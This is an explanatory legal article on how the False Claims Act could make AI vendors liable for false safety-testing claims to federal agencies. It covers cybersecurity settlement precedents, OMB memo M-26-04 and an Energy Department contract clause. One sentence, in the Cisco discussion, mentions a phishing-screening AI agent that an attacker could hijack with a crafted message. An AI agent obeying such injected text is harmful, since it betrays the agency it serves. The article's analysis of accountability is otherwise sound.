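# False Claims Act liability for AI vendors' safety and security statements

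## How the False Claims Act works

The False Claims Act is the law most likely to make an AI company pay for falsely telling a federal agency that it has tested a model for dangerous behavior. This U.S. statute, which dates from the Civil War, imposes civil liability on anyone who knowingly uses a falsehood to get money from the federal government. A company that loses such a case owes up to three times what the government lost, plus penalties. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, and most new cases now start that way.

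The Act covers lying for federal money, whatever the lie concerns. It doesn't mention AI, but a case about an untested model would look much like a case about any other untested product. In February 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio announced settlements of similar allegations against two paving suppliers, Kokosing Materials ($17.5 million) and Barrett Paving Materials ($12.5 million) (*Asphalt companies agree to pay $30 million to settle False Claims Act allegations*). Ohio requires companies to test the recipe for an asphalt mixture and submit the results before they start work on a federally funded road. According to the government, both companies repeatedly skipped the tests and submitted data copied from earlier recipes, each for about twelve years.

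The comparison gives only limited support to an AI case. Ohio had specified in writing which tests it wanted and when, which an agency buying a chatbot may not have done. The companies also settled, so no court decided whether the government was right.

### What the government has to prove

Lawyers usually break a violation into four elements. Congress defined three of them in the liability section of the Act, the U.S. Code's *False claims*, and left the fourth, falsity, to the courts. For an AI vendor they might look like this:

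- Claim, a request for federal payment: the company sends an agency an invoice for a year's access to its model.
- Falsity: the company has told the agency that it tested whether the model helps people break into computer networks, and nobody ran the test.
- Scienter, the required state of mind: the executive who approved that statement had read an email from the testing team explaining that the work had not begun.
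- Materiality, whether the falsehood would tend to influence the decision to pay: the agency had told bidders that it would not pay for an untested model.

A claim can be a request for money made to the federal government. It can also be a request made to a contractor or grantee, if the money serves a government program or interest and the federal government supplied some of it or will reimburse it. A company paving state roads in Ohio can therefore be subject to the Act. The Act also covers anyone who causes another person to present a false claim. An AI developer that sells only through a reseller or cloud provider and never deals with an agency can be liable if the reseller relies on the developer's false statement when billing the government.

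The government can prove scienter by showing actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth, or reckless disregard of it. It does not have to prove that anyone specifically intended to defraud it. An executive who tells the testing team not to send its results to the sales department may be deliberately ignorant, and one who signs a statement about testing without asking whether any took place may be reckless. An honest mistake, even a careless one, does not meet the standard.

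Congress added a definition of materiality to the Act in 2009. A statement is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence, or be capable of ..." the payment. Read literally, this test is easy to meet, but courts have since applied it more strictly than its wording suggests.

A company also violates the Act when it knowingly conceals or avoids a debt to the government. Lawyers call this a reverse false claim. The *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* from the law firm Gibson Dunn describes a South Carolina jury's $15 million verdict in March 2026 against a contractor that, the relators alleged, had avoided paying for lost government property. A dispute over safety testing would seldom take this form, since the usual complaint would be that the agency paid for something it did not get.

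### Three routes to liability

A falsehood can enter a sale at different moments, and the label that lawyers put on a case depends largely on when it did.

The simplest route is express certification, in which the seller states outright that it has met a requirement when it has not. The AI company would do this if it attached to its invoice a signed statement that it had completed the safety tests in the contract when it had not. *Asphalt Contractor to Pay Nearly $1.3 Million to Settle Claims*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Minnesota, describes a similar case. It announced a settlement over allegations that Anderson Brothers Construction had routinely falsified quality test results from 2017 through 2022 and submitted them when it sought payment for road work. When a false document accompanies the request for payment, the two sides have less to dispute, mainly what the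 company knew and whether the falsehood mattered to the government.

Under the theory of implied certification, a claim for payment can be false because of what it leaves out. Suppose the contract requires tests, the AI company skips them, and it then sends an invoice for a year of model access that doesn't mention them. On this theory, billing for specific goods or services while hiding the breach of an important requirement is a misleading half-truth, because the invoice implies that the agency got what it ordered. The Supreme Court accepted a version of the theory in 2016. The argument for it is that a contractor could otherwise escape the Act by keeping its invoices uninformative. Contractors object that a federal contract can contain hundreds of requirements, many of them trivial, and that a prosecutor or a disgruntled employee could turn any missed one into a fraud case. Courts must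 rely on materiality to decide which breaches count, so it matters far more here than in a case about a signed false statement.

Under a theory of fraudulent inducement, invoices that accurately describe what a company delivered can still be false claims if the company lied to win the contract. Suppose a company lies about its testing in a bid, the agency chooses it partly for that reason, and the contract never mentions testing. That one statement in the bid can make years of later invoices false claims. The Ohio allegations partly fit this theory, since the copied data went to the state for approval before paving began. For AI vendors, the theory seems the natural route when a vendor made safety statements during the sale that were left out of the contract. The difficulty is proving that those statements helped win the contract.

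Nothing forces the government to choose among these theories at the start, and a complaint can plead more than one.

### How a whistleblower's suit proceeds

The Justice Department can bring a case itself, but more often a private person, called the relator, files a qui tam suit on behalf of both the government and themselves. The relator might be an engineer at the AI company who knows that the tests never happened.

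The engineer files a complaint in federal court in the government's name. The complaint is sealed, so the public cannot read it and the company does not receive a copy. The engineer must also give the government a written disclosure of substantially all the material evidence the engineer has. In an AI case, that might include test logs, internal messages and drafts of the company's statements to the agency.

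The seal lasts at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates. Judges can extend it for good cause, and the government routinely requests and gets extensions, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Issues Guidance to Expedite FCA Investigations Involving Benefits Fraud*. In May 2026 the department issued guidance to speed up its reviews, but it covers only suits about benefit programs that states run with federal money, such as Medicaid, so it would not speed up a suit over an AI contract.

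At the end of the investigation, the department decides whether to intervene (take over the case). If it does, its lawyers run the litigation and the engineer stays on as a party with limited say. If it declines, the engineer may carry on alone. The government can also dismiss the suit over the engineer's objection, after notice and a chance for a hearing. *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that revised department guidelines encourage prosecutors to do so more often.

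Most relators do not get the government's help. The Justice Department's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026) reports that the department pursued about 22% of qui tam suits in recent years. Yet the cases it pursued account for $53.1 billion of the $61 billion in qui tam settlements and judgments since October 1986, according to the department's *Fraud Statistics*. Some of that gap must come from selection, since government lawyers have good reason to take the strongest and largest cases. A relator they turn down must also proceed without their investigators and their credibility with the agency that bought the product.

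The company has 20 days to respond after the court lifts the seal and the company receives the complaint. The case then proceeds like other civil litigation toward a settlement or a trial. The government may settle over the relator's objection if the judge holds a hearing and finds the terms fair, adequate and reasonable. Settlements typically leave the allegations unproven, as the Ohio ones did. They are good evidence of what the Justice Department is willing to pursue and what companies will pay to end a case, but weaker evidence of what a court would hold.

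If the suit brings in money, the relator receives a share. Under the U.S. Code, that share is 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government intervened, depending on how much the relator contributed. It rises to 25% to 30% if the government declined, to compensate for the extra cost and risk of going alone. On a $10 million settlement, the engineer would receive $1.5 million to $2.5 million with government intervention and $2.5 million to $3 million without it.

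Actual awards tend to be near the bottom of those ranges. According to the department's figures, awards from October 1986 through September 2024 totaled about 17% of recoveries in cases the government pursued and 24% in cases it declined. The second figure can fall below the legal minimum because the department calculates awards only on the part of a recovery that comes from the relator's own claims, and pays them only from money it has collected.

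### History and scale

The Act became law in 1863, as Bloomberg Law notes in *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025* (2026). Contractors were cheating the Union Army at the time. *The False Claims Act Works* (2026), published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes the sale to the army of 1,000 mules at $119 apiece, some of them blind and diseased. It also explains that the original law offered relators half of whatever the government recovered. In 1943 Congress cut the reward and barred suits based on information the government already had, and private enforcement declined sharply. Public enforcement did not make up for the decline. A 1981 report found that the Justice Department had taken civil action in only 28 of 393 civil fraud cases that other agencies had referred to it. Grassley sponsored the amendments that President Reagan signed on October 27, 1986,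 after scandals over the Pentagon's $640 toilet seats and $435 hammers. They raised the relator's share and replaced double damages and a $2,000 penalty with triple damages and larger penalties. Relators filed 31 suits in fiscal year 1987. There is still a constitutional argument over whether private people may sue for the government at all, though the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) that a federal appeals court rejected one version of it on September 1, 2026.

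Relators filed 1,297 suits in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, up from the previous record of 980 the year before. Settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion, also a record, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. They have totaled more than $85 billion since the 1986 amendments.

The government has not yet collected all of the 2025 money. The TAF Coalition, in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, notes that the total includes a $1.6 billion judgment against the drug maker Janssen and a $290 million judgment against CVS Caremark, both on appeal. Without those two judgments, the 2025 total is about $5 billion, less than the totals for 2014 and 2021.

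Health care produced over $5.7 billion of the 2025 total, or roughly 83%. Cases in which the Defense Department was the main client agency brought in $634 million, and all other cases brought in about $533 million. A case against an AI vendor would belong to one of those two smaller groups, where the government has much less experience, unless the buyer were a health agency.

The Justice Department had received more than 780 qui tam suits in fiscal year 2026 as of April, the date of the latest official count. Gibson Dunn tallied over $1.8 billion in the settlements and judgments it reviewed from the first half of calendar 2026. Much of the growth in filings comes from data miners, people and companies that search public records for signs of fraud. They have filed more than 45% of qui tam suits since fiscal year 2024. Their methods, which work well on lists of pandemic loans, would work badly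 on a missing safety test because the evidence is on the company's own servers. An AI case would therefore probably still need someone like the engineer.

The Justice Department can also change what it pursues without Congress amending the Act. In 2021 it decided to pursue contractors that misstated their cybersecurity. In 2025 it began using the Act against contractors whose diversity programs it considers discriminatory. Of those contractors, IBM agreed to pay about $17 million in April 2026 and Accenture $25 million that September, neither admitting wrongdoing.

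## What the cybersecurity settlements punished

The Justice Department began focusing on cybersecurity on October 6, 2021, when Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco launched the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. Under the initiative, the department's civil fraud lawyers would use the existing False Claims Act against contractors and grant recipients that fell short on computer security. The initiative is the best available precedent for AI safety because federal agencies that buy AI models, like those that hire contractors to hold sensitive data, depend heavily on what sellers tell them about things the agencies can't easily inspect.

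The Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Announces New Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative* lists three kinds of conduct the department would pursue: knowingly selling deficient cybersecurity products or services, knowingly misrepresenting security practices, and knowingly violating obligations to monitor and report incidents and breaches. Monaco emphasized the last, saying that companies had stayed silent for too long because they mistakenly believed it was "less risky to hide a breach than to bring it forward."

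An AI vendor could do any of these things. It could sell a model whose safeguards don't work, or say nothing after its model breaks into someone else's computers. Its system card, the developer's published account of a model's testing, risks and safeguards, could describe tests that nobody ran.

The Trump administration abandoned many of its predecessor's enforcement priorities but kept this one. It has largely dropped the Initiative's name, though private lawyers still use it. The department's announcements of settlements with MORSECORP, Illumina and Honeywell don't mention the Initiative, and Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) attributes the name to the Biden administration.

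The department counted nine cybersecurity settlements worth more than $52 million for fiscal year 2025, less than 1% of its total under the Act that year. The law firm Hogan Lovells, which counts by calendar year, found seven settlements worth nearly $50 million in 2025, out of 16 worth more than $80 million since the launch. The program is small on either count, and most of its money has come in under the second administration to run it.

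### The main settlements

The table starts with Cisco, which settled two years before the Initiative existed. The fourth column shows what the government or the relator said each company had misled its customer about. Most of the companies denied the allegations.

| Date | Company | Amount | Alleged falsehood | Relator | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Cisco | $8.6 million | Video surveillance software met federal security standards | Yes | None alleged |
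| July 2022 | Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million | Company complied with security rules in its contracts | Yes | Not the basis of the case |
| September 2023 | Verizon | $4.1 million | Internet service for agencies had the required controls | No, company disclosed it | None alleged |
| June 2024 | Guidehouse and Nan McKay | $11.3 million | Rent-aid website had gone through security testing | Yes | Yes |
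| October 2024 | Penn State | $1.25 million | University met Pentagon security requirements | Yes | None alleged |
| February 2025 | Health Net Federal Services | Over $11 million | Company scanned for and fixed flaws on time | None named | Company denied any data loss |
| March 2025 | MORSECORP | $4.6 million | SPRS score of 104 | Yes | None alleged |
| May 2025 | Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Company met Pentagon security requirements | Yes | None alleged |
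| July 2025 | Hill ASC | Almost $15 million | Company had qualified to sell cybersecurity services, among other claims | None named | None alleged |
| July 2025 | Illumina | $9.8 million | DNA sequencers' software followed security standards | Yes | None alleged |
| September 2025 | Georgia Tech | $875,000 | SPRS score of 98 | Yes | None alleged |
| September 2026 | Honeywell Aerospace | $2.04 million | One network met Pentagon security requirements | Yes | None alleged |
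| November 2026 | ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million | Companies met security requirements in Army, missile defense and NASA contracts | Yes | None alleged |
| November 2026 | Johnson Controls | $5 million | Company controlled access to protected information | Yes | One in 2023, settled separately |

In a smaller case, Swiss Automation, an Illinois company that machines metal parts, paid $421,234 over poorly protected drawings of parts it made for defense contractors, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. In the government's view, the company caused false claims rather than submitting them, because it sold to the contractors and not to the Pentagon.

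Hill ASC, a technology contractor also known as Hill Associates, agreed in July 2025 to pay more than ILC Dover's $13 million. *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million* (Whistleblower Law Collaborative, 2026), a press release from the firm that represented the relator, nevertheless calls the ILC Dover settlement a record. So does *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (Smoak, 2026), although its text limits the claim to the past two years, a period that easily includes the Hill ASC agreement.

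The label can be defended by excluding Hill's settlement as a mixed case, which makes ILC Dover's the largest in the table. Hill's settlement covered a variety of allegations, including an unusual cybersecurity allegation that Hill had billed agencies for specialized security work without passing the technical evaluation its contract required. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, more cautiously called ILC Dover's one of the bigger settlements.

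### MORSECORP and the score of 104

Defense contractors often keep sensitive government information on their own computers. Those that do must generally meet 110 security requirements in SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The requirements cover matters such as who can log in, how the company encrypts data, and whether it has a written security plan. The contractor grades itself and enters the result, called an SPRS score, in a Pentagon database, the Supplier Performance Risk System.

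A perfect score is 110. For each unmet requirement, the contractor subtracts five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of its network or theft of defense information, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be minor. Because many requirements are worth five points, a company that met no requirements at all would score -203.

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that works for the Army and the Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. That is six points below the maximum of 110, which allows for at most six unmet requirements. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually -142, or 252 points below the maximum. At that score, the company would have been missing at least 51 of the 110 requirements, even if every gap had been of the most serious kind.

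MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the database for another eleven months. It corrected the score in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company admitted these facts in the settlement, which is rare. It also admitted that for more than four years it had used an outside company to host its email without making sure the host met federal security requirements, and that until January 2021 it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems.

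The eleven months MORSECORP left its score uncorrected probably hurt its position more than the size of the gap. A company can honestly misjudge its own security, and the admitted facts do not establish that anyone at MORSECORP knew in January 2021 that the score of 104 was wrong. After the consultant's report, the company could no longer plausibly claim ignorance. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if it told an agency that its model refused nearly all requests for help with hacking, received a far lower figure from an outside tester, and kept billing without correcting the claim.

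### Georgia Tech and the campus system

Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab did cyber-defense research for the Pentagon, which required a cybersecurity score as a condition of winning the contracts. In December 2020, the university and its contracting arm, Georgia Tech Research Corporation, reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system. No such system existed, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Suit Against Georgia Institute of Technology*.

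In a 99-page complaint, the Justice Department (2024) cited former Georgia Tech employees who said the score was for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that didn't correspond to any actual research. Nobody had calculated a score for the lab itself. The government also said that the lab, whose researchers studied computer attacks, had failed to install, update or run antivirus software on its machines. According to Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags*, the research corporation had certified that the payments it received were in accordance with its agreements and had not mentioned the gaps.

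This may be the most useful of the score cases for AI, because the score could have been accurate and still misleading. AI developers test particular versions of a model in particular configurations. A developer could test a model with all its filters on, publish the results, and then sell an agency a later version with some filters removed so that the agency's analysts can work on malware. The published results would be accurate for the model tested but could badly mislead the agency about the one it bought.

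Two members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity staff had filed the suit in 2022, and the government took it over in August 2024. This was the first cybersecurity fraud case in which federal lawyers led the litigation, according to *What to Know (and Do) About DOJ's Efforts to Identify and Prosecute* (Nannis, 2024). Georgia Tech asked the judge to dismiss the suit, citing, among other things, the exemption in the Pentagon's security rules for "fundamental research," a category of academic work.

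The judge never ruled on the argument. The parties went to mediation and told the court in May 2025 that they had a tentative deal, and the department announced it on September 30, as Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025) reports. The settlement was for $875,000, less than Penn State had paid in a case that never got as far. The amount may have been lower because the research argument worried the government or because the contracts in dispute were small.

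### Illumina and flaws in the product

Most of these cases concern the contractor's own network. An agency buying access to an AI model also has reason to care about the developer's network, since someone could steal the agency's data from there. But the agency mostly cares about how the product behaves, so Illumina is the closest match.

From February 2016 to September 2023, Illumina sold federal agencies DNA-sequencing machines whose software had security vulnerabilities, according to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The government alleged that Illumina knowingly left security out of the software's design, development, installation and later monitoring, gave too few resources to the people responsible for it, and failed to correct design features that created vulnerabilities. It also alleged that the company falsely represented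 that the software followed standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization.

All complex software has flaws, so selling flawed software can't be fraud by itself. The same is true of AI models, since determined users can usually get around their safeguards. The government therefore needed more than flaws in its case against Illumina. It alleged that the company made a false statement about security standards and, separately, that its security program had too few staff, received too little attention, and lacked an adequate system for finding and fixing problems.

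The statement about standards looks like an ordinary basis for a False Claims Act claim. An AI company makes a comparable statement when it tells an agency that it follows its own safety framework, the policy a developer publishes on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. The allegation that the program was failing would extend liability much further if a court accepted it, because an AI vendor with an overstretched testing team might then be liable even if it had written nothing false.

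It is also much easier to contest. People can disagree in good faith about how many security engineers are enough. Even the charge about standards was vague as made public. Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider* notes that the government did not specify which standards it meant. Illumina denied the accusations and said it had settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*.

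Cisco's 2019 settlement was an earlier product case. Venable (2019) summarizes the relator's two arguments about the company's Video Surveillance Manager. The first was that Cisco had broken a contractual promise to meet NIST standards. The second was that the product was worthless to agencies because it failed to improve their security and in many cases weakened the protection that their other systems provided. The second argument could also apply to some AI products, such as an AI agent that reads an agency's email to catch phishing but that an attacker can hijack with a cleverly worded message. Cisco settled for $8.6 million, so no court decided whether its product was worthless.

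### Honeywell and ILC Dover

In the Honeywell Aerospace settlement of September 1, 2026, the government alleged only that one network in one business unit, under one contract, did not comply with NIST SP 800-171 from April 2020 through December 2023. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) mentions no inflated score and no breach. The government considered the invoices false because the unit sent them while the network fell short of contract and regulatory requirements. Honeywell paid $2,042,518, of which $375,823 went to the relator, former employee Rachel Tenney.

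Tenney's suit may have contained more than the press release describes, but the case as announced is close to the simplest form of implied certification.

ILC Dover, a Delaware company known for making spacesuits, and its affiliate ILC Astrospace settled on November 3, 2026, for more than six times as much. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2024 and involved contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The government said ILC had used an outside company to store sensitive data in the cloud without proper safeguards, and had not developed and updated the required security plan for each of its systems. MORSECORP had admitted to very similar failings.

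Ingersoll Rand, an industrial manufacturer, bought ILC Dover in June 2024. Starks reports that the company says it learned of the problem after the purchase and had ILC in compliance by October. If that account is right, the company took only four months to fix a problem that had allegedly lasted six years, so the obstacle was probably not technical. Ingersoll Rand settled without admitting liability.

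Less than two weeks later, Johnson Controls, which supplies heating and cooling systems for federal buildings, and two of its subsidiaries agreed to pay $5 million over contracts with NASA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Justice. AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026) gives the period as January 2018 to August 2025. The government alleged that the company knew too little about its own information systems to control who had access to protected information, and that its plans for correcting weaknesses were incomplete and not fully carried out.

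### Breaches, checklists and insiders

Almost none of these companies paid because of a breach. In the Illumina agreement, the government contended that the company's claims were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred." The reasoning is that the agency paid for a secure product and did not get one. On the same reasoning, the government could sue an AI vendor over a test it skipped before the model did any harm. The lack of harm may still matter later, because it makes the government's loss harder to measure.

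The Guidehouse case did involve a breach. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, and its subcontractor Nan McKay ran the website where low-income New Yorkers applied for federal rent aid during the pandemic. Their contracts required security testing before the site went live. The site opened in June 2021, and the state took it down about twelve hours later because applicants' personal information was visible online. Both companies admitted they had not completed the tests. An AI vendor that releases a model to an agency before finishing the evaluations its contract requires would be doing almost the same thing, and the evidence against it would be about as simple.

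Most of these cases involved simple evidence. A written security plan either exists or doesn't. Health Net, which administered a military health program, allegedly failed to scan its systems for vulnerabilities on time, which can be checked against the dates of the scans. The government had usually put the requirement in writing, often by reference to the same list of 110 items, and at least four of the 2025 settlements depended on that list. AI has no equivalent. No federal database holds a safety score for each model, and a vendor that says its model is "rigorously tested" has made a much less specific claim than MORSECORP did when it reported a score of 104.

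In November 2025, the Pentagon began a three-year rollout of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a program that requires contractors to assess their security periodically, in some cases through an outside assessor, and to affirm the results. Hogan Lovells expects false affirmations to make False Claims Act cases easier to bring. The firm mostly represents defendants in such cases, so it has some reason to stress the danger, but its reasoning seems sound because an affirmation is an express certification.

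Insiders brought most of the cases. Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend* (2025) notes that the relator against Raytheon was its former director of engineering, who sued in August 2021. The relator against Illumina was a former director who managed products already on the market. The relator against ILC Dover had been its head of cybersecurity, and one of the two relators against Johnson Controls had managed its data security governance program, according to Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny*. Their jobs required them to know whether the company's statements were true. At an AI company, their counterparts would be the staff who run the evaluations and those who write the system cards.

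The reliance on insiders also skews the record. The public cases mostly involve companies where a knowledgeable employee became angry or worried enough to hire a lawyer, though a few involve companies that reported themselves, such as Verizon and the defense contractor Aero Turbine. These cases don't show how many other companies submitted scores like MORSECORP's but had no such employee.

The suits are also slow by the standards of the AI industry. The Raytheon case took almost four years from filing to settlement. The Illumina case took just under two years, and Policy Authority puts the ILC Dover and Johnson Controls cases at roughly two. An AI company might release several generations of models in that time, so a settlement would usually concern a product that the agency had already replaced.

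### What the courts have not decided

No court has found any company in the table liable. When Hogan Lovells reviewed the field after the end of 2025, the government had filed its own complaint in only one of the relators' cases, the one against Georgia Tech. In the others, it typically investigated for a long time and joined the suit only when settling it. In 2019, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the suit against Aerojet Rocketdyne, as Carlton Fields' *Recent Cases Indicate Viability of False Claims Act* describes, but that company also settled before a verdict.

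Almost all the agreements say, as Raytheon's does, that the settlement is neither an admission of liability by the defendants nor a concession by the government that its claims are not well founded. Raytheon denied the allegations and paid $8.4 million. MORSECORP, Guidehouse and Nan McKay are exceptions because they admitted facts, but admitting facts is different from a judge deciding that those facts violate the Act.

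The settlements leave open the legal questions an AI vendor would fight over. These include whether an invoice becomes false because a network fell short of some of 110 requirements, whether the Army would have stopped paying if it had known, and what a DNA sequencer is worth if it works perfectly but has a security hole. A company might pay $5 million because it expected to lose on every one of these questions, or because it expected to win only after years of expensive litigation against its largest customer. A defendant that loses at trial owes triple damages, so settling can be sensible even for one that is likely to win. The government also has reasons to accept less, including the risk of a ruling that would weaken its later cases.

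Similar facts may also reach a jury through a criminal prosecution. Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under the False Claims Act in 2025* reports that in December 2025 a grand jury in Washington indicted a former senior manager of a government contractor for allegedly misleading agencies over several years about the security of a cloud platform that the Army used. Prosecutors must prove the charges beyond a reasonable doubt, so an acquittal would reveal little about how a civil case would have gone.

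### The unreported incident

None of the settlements in the table rests mainly on a company's failure to report an incident, although such failures were one of the Initiative's three targets and the one Monaco spoke about most pointedly. Lawyers expected such cases. *DOJ’s Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative*, an early Briefing Papers guide for government contractors, had a separate section on violations of incident reporting rules.

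A few cases come close to punishing a failure to report an incident. The government faulted Illumina for failing to disclose or fix a "severe" vulnerability that a third party had found in its software, but a vulnerability is a weakness, not an incident. MORSECORP admitted that it hadn't made sure its email host complied with the Pentagon's rules on reporting incidents, but nobody alleged that there had been an incident to report.

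Johnson Controls had a data breach between February and September 2023 and agreed to pay $5.475 million to settle a class action by people whose information may have been exposed, according to Levine (2026), in *Johnson Controls $5.475M Data Breach Settlement*. The breach fell in the middle of the period that the company's settlement with the government covers. But the allegations that the Justice Department announced concern access controls and security plans, and don't include hiding the breach from federal customers.

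The reasons for this gap are guesswork. A missing security plan affects every invoice for years, while a concealed incident may be a single event that the government can tie to few payments. It's also hard to say what an agency lost by hearing about a breach in June instead of March. And if a company hides an incident well, fewer employees know about it and could sue. The same difficulties would arise if an AI company failed to tell an agency about a model's dangerous behavior. An employee who sued over that failure could cite Monaco's speech, but no settlement.

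## Which AI safety statements are tied to federal payments

The False Claims Act covers a false statement about AI safety only if the statement is connected to a claim for federal money. An AI company that exaggerates its testing in a bid for a federal contract may owe the government millions of dollars, but the Act doesn't apply if the same exaggeration appears only in a blog post that no federal customer considers.

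In the cybersecurity cases, the connection to federal payments was usually easy to see because the contracts spelled out the requirements. AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to say about safety. That began to change in December 2025, when the White House told agencies to start asking vendors for documents that many developers had been publishing voluntarily. In 2026, the Energy Department and the General Services Administration (GSA) wrote their own contract clauses. GSA negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can buy from.

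### Where the statement appears

A company may write that it red-teamed a model before release, meaning that its staff or outside experts deliberately attacked the model to find out how it fails. The legal risk of that statement depends heavily on where it appears.

A safety statement is most closely tied to payment when it is a warranty in the contract or part of an attestation that the vendor signs to get paid. The government can then show the link with little more than the contract and an invoice. It still matters whether the statement describes the past or promises future conduct. "We red-teamed this model" is either true or false on the day the vendor signs. Breaking a promise such as "We will red-team each new version" is ordinarily a breach of contract and not fraud, unless the vendor never intended to keep the promise or hides the breach while it continues to bill.

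The company might instead make the statement in a bid, perhaps by attaching the model's system card. The government would then argue fraudulent inducement, meaning that the false statement led the agency to choose the company and therefore to pay it. That argument is much easier to make if the agency announced that it would score bidders on safety. If the agency merely filed the card, the company can argue that it won on price.

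Vendors keep making statements after they win a contract, such as answers to an agency's questions, notices about updates and periodic reviews. A false report in the tenth month can affect the agency's decision to pay the eleventh invoice, but not its decisions to pay the first nine, although those invoices may be false for some other reason. Failing to disclose information can also count if the contract required the vendor to disclose it.

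System cards and safety frameworks that no contract mentions have the weakest tie to federal payments. A case based on one of them is still possible, because the Act doesn't require a company to have made its false statement to the government. But the plaintiff would have to prove that the document affected a federal purchase, for example with an email in which an agency official cited the system card as a reason to buy. A company can also tie its safety framework to federal payments itself, by linking to the framework in a bid or signing a contract that commits it to follow the framework.

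### The White House memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on December 11, 2025. The memo is mainly about political bias. It carries out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which says that the large language models agencies buy (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) should be truthful and ideologically neutral.

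To check whether a model qualifies, agencies must request four things when they invite bids:

- an acceptable use policy, which says what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card
- tutorials, guides or similar resources for users
- a way for users to report outputs that are untruthful or ideologically slanted

The card is the most important of the four for safety. OMB notes that such cards often summarize the training process, the risks the developer identified, its efforts to reduce them, and the model's benchmark scores. Leading developers' system cards also tend to describe tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The memo, which is about political neutrality, therefore puts safety claims into federal procurement files, apparently as a side effect.

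Agencies can ask for more when they think a particular use requires it. OMB's examples include the results of bias evaluations, the kinds of output the vendor's filters block, and the vendor's use of red-teaming. But OMB says these requests should focus on actions directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality, and it describes red-teaming only as a protection against biased output. The memo therefore does little to help an official find out whether the vendor tested for assistance with biological weapons.

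The memo binds only agencies, so vendors can't violate it. It sets no minimum content for a card, so a vendor could send two vague pages containing few statements specific enough to be false. The memo's main effect for the False Claims Act is to move the card from the developer's website into the bid. A footnote allows agencies to use these disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, provided the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. An agency that included safety among those factors would create useful evidence for a later fraudulent inducement case.

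The memo applies to solicitations and orders that agencies issue after its date. Agencies should add the new terms to older contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend the contract. OMB also tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to payment. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise, but terms already in contracts would presumably remain in effect.

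### The Energy Department clause

The Energy Department turned the memo into contract language. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a department letter dated May 8, 2026, requires its contracting officers, who sign and manage its contracts, to put a clause from April into new contracts for AI systems and services. The letter also covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

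The clause requires more on safety than the memo does. Throughout the contract, the vendor must maintain documentation of the model's capabilities, intended uses, limitations and "known risks." It must notify the government in writing before making material changes to the model's architecture, safety policies or content filters that are reasonably likely to affect the safety or accuracy of what the government receives. It must verify again that the system complies with the clause at least once a year, unless the government sets another schedule. The vendor also warrants that it used reasonably designed processes to make the model's answers factual, including evaluations on appropriate benchmarks.

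The phrase "known risks" fits the Act well because the government has to prove what a company knew. If the vendor's researchers wrote a memo about a danger that the documentation omits, the vendor will struggle to call the omission an honest mistake. But a vendor that never looked for the danger may have nothing to document.

The department can also ask the vendor to describe the "pre-deployment red-teaming and adversarial testing performed." The vendor must then describe any testing it did, but the clause doesn't require it to do any. A vendor that had done none could comply by saying so. A False Claims Act case under this part of the clause would therefore need to show that the vendor lied about its testing, not just that it failed to test.

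The vendor might argue that the department asked only about bias testing, because the clause is called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles" and OMB discusses red-teaming only in connection with bias. The department seems to have the better argument, because the clause refers to red-teaming and adversarial testing without limiting either to bias, and elsewhere it mentions the safety of outputs. A contracting officer could avoid the dispute by specifying in the request which tests it covers.

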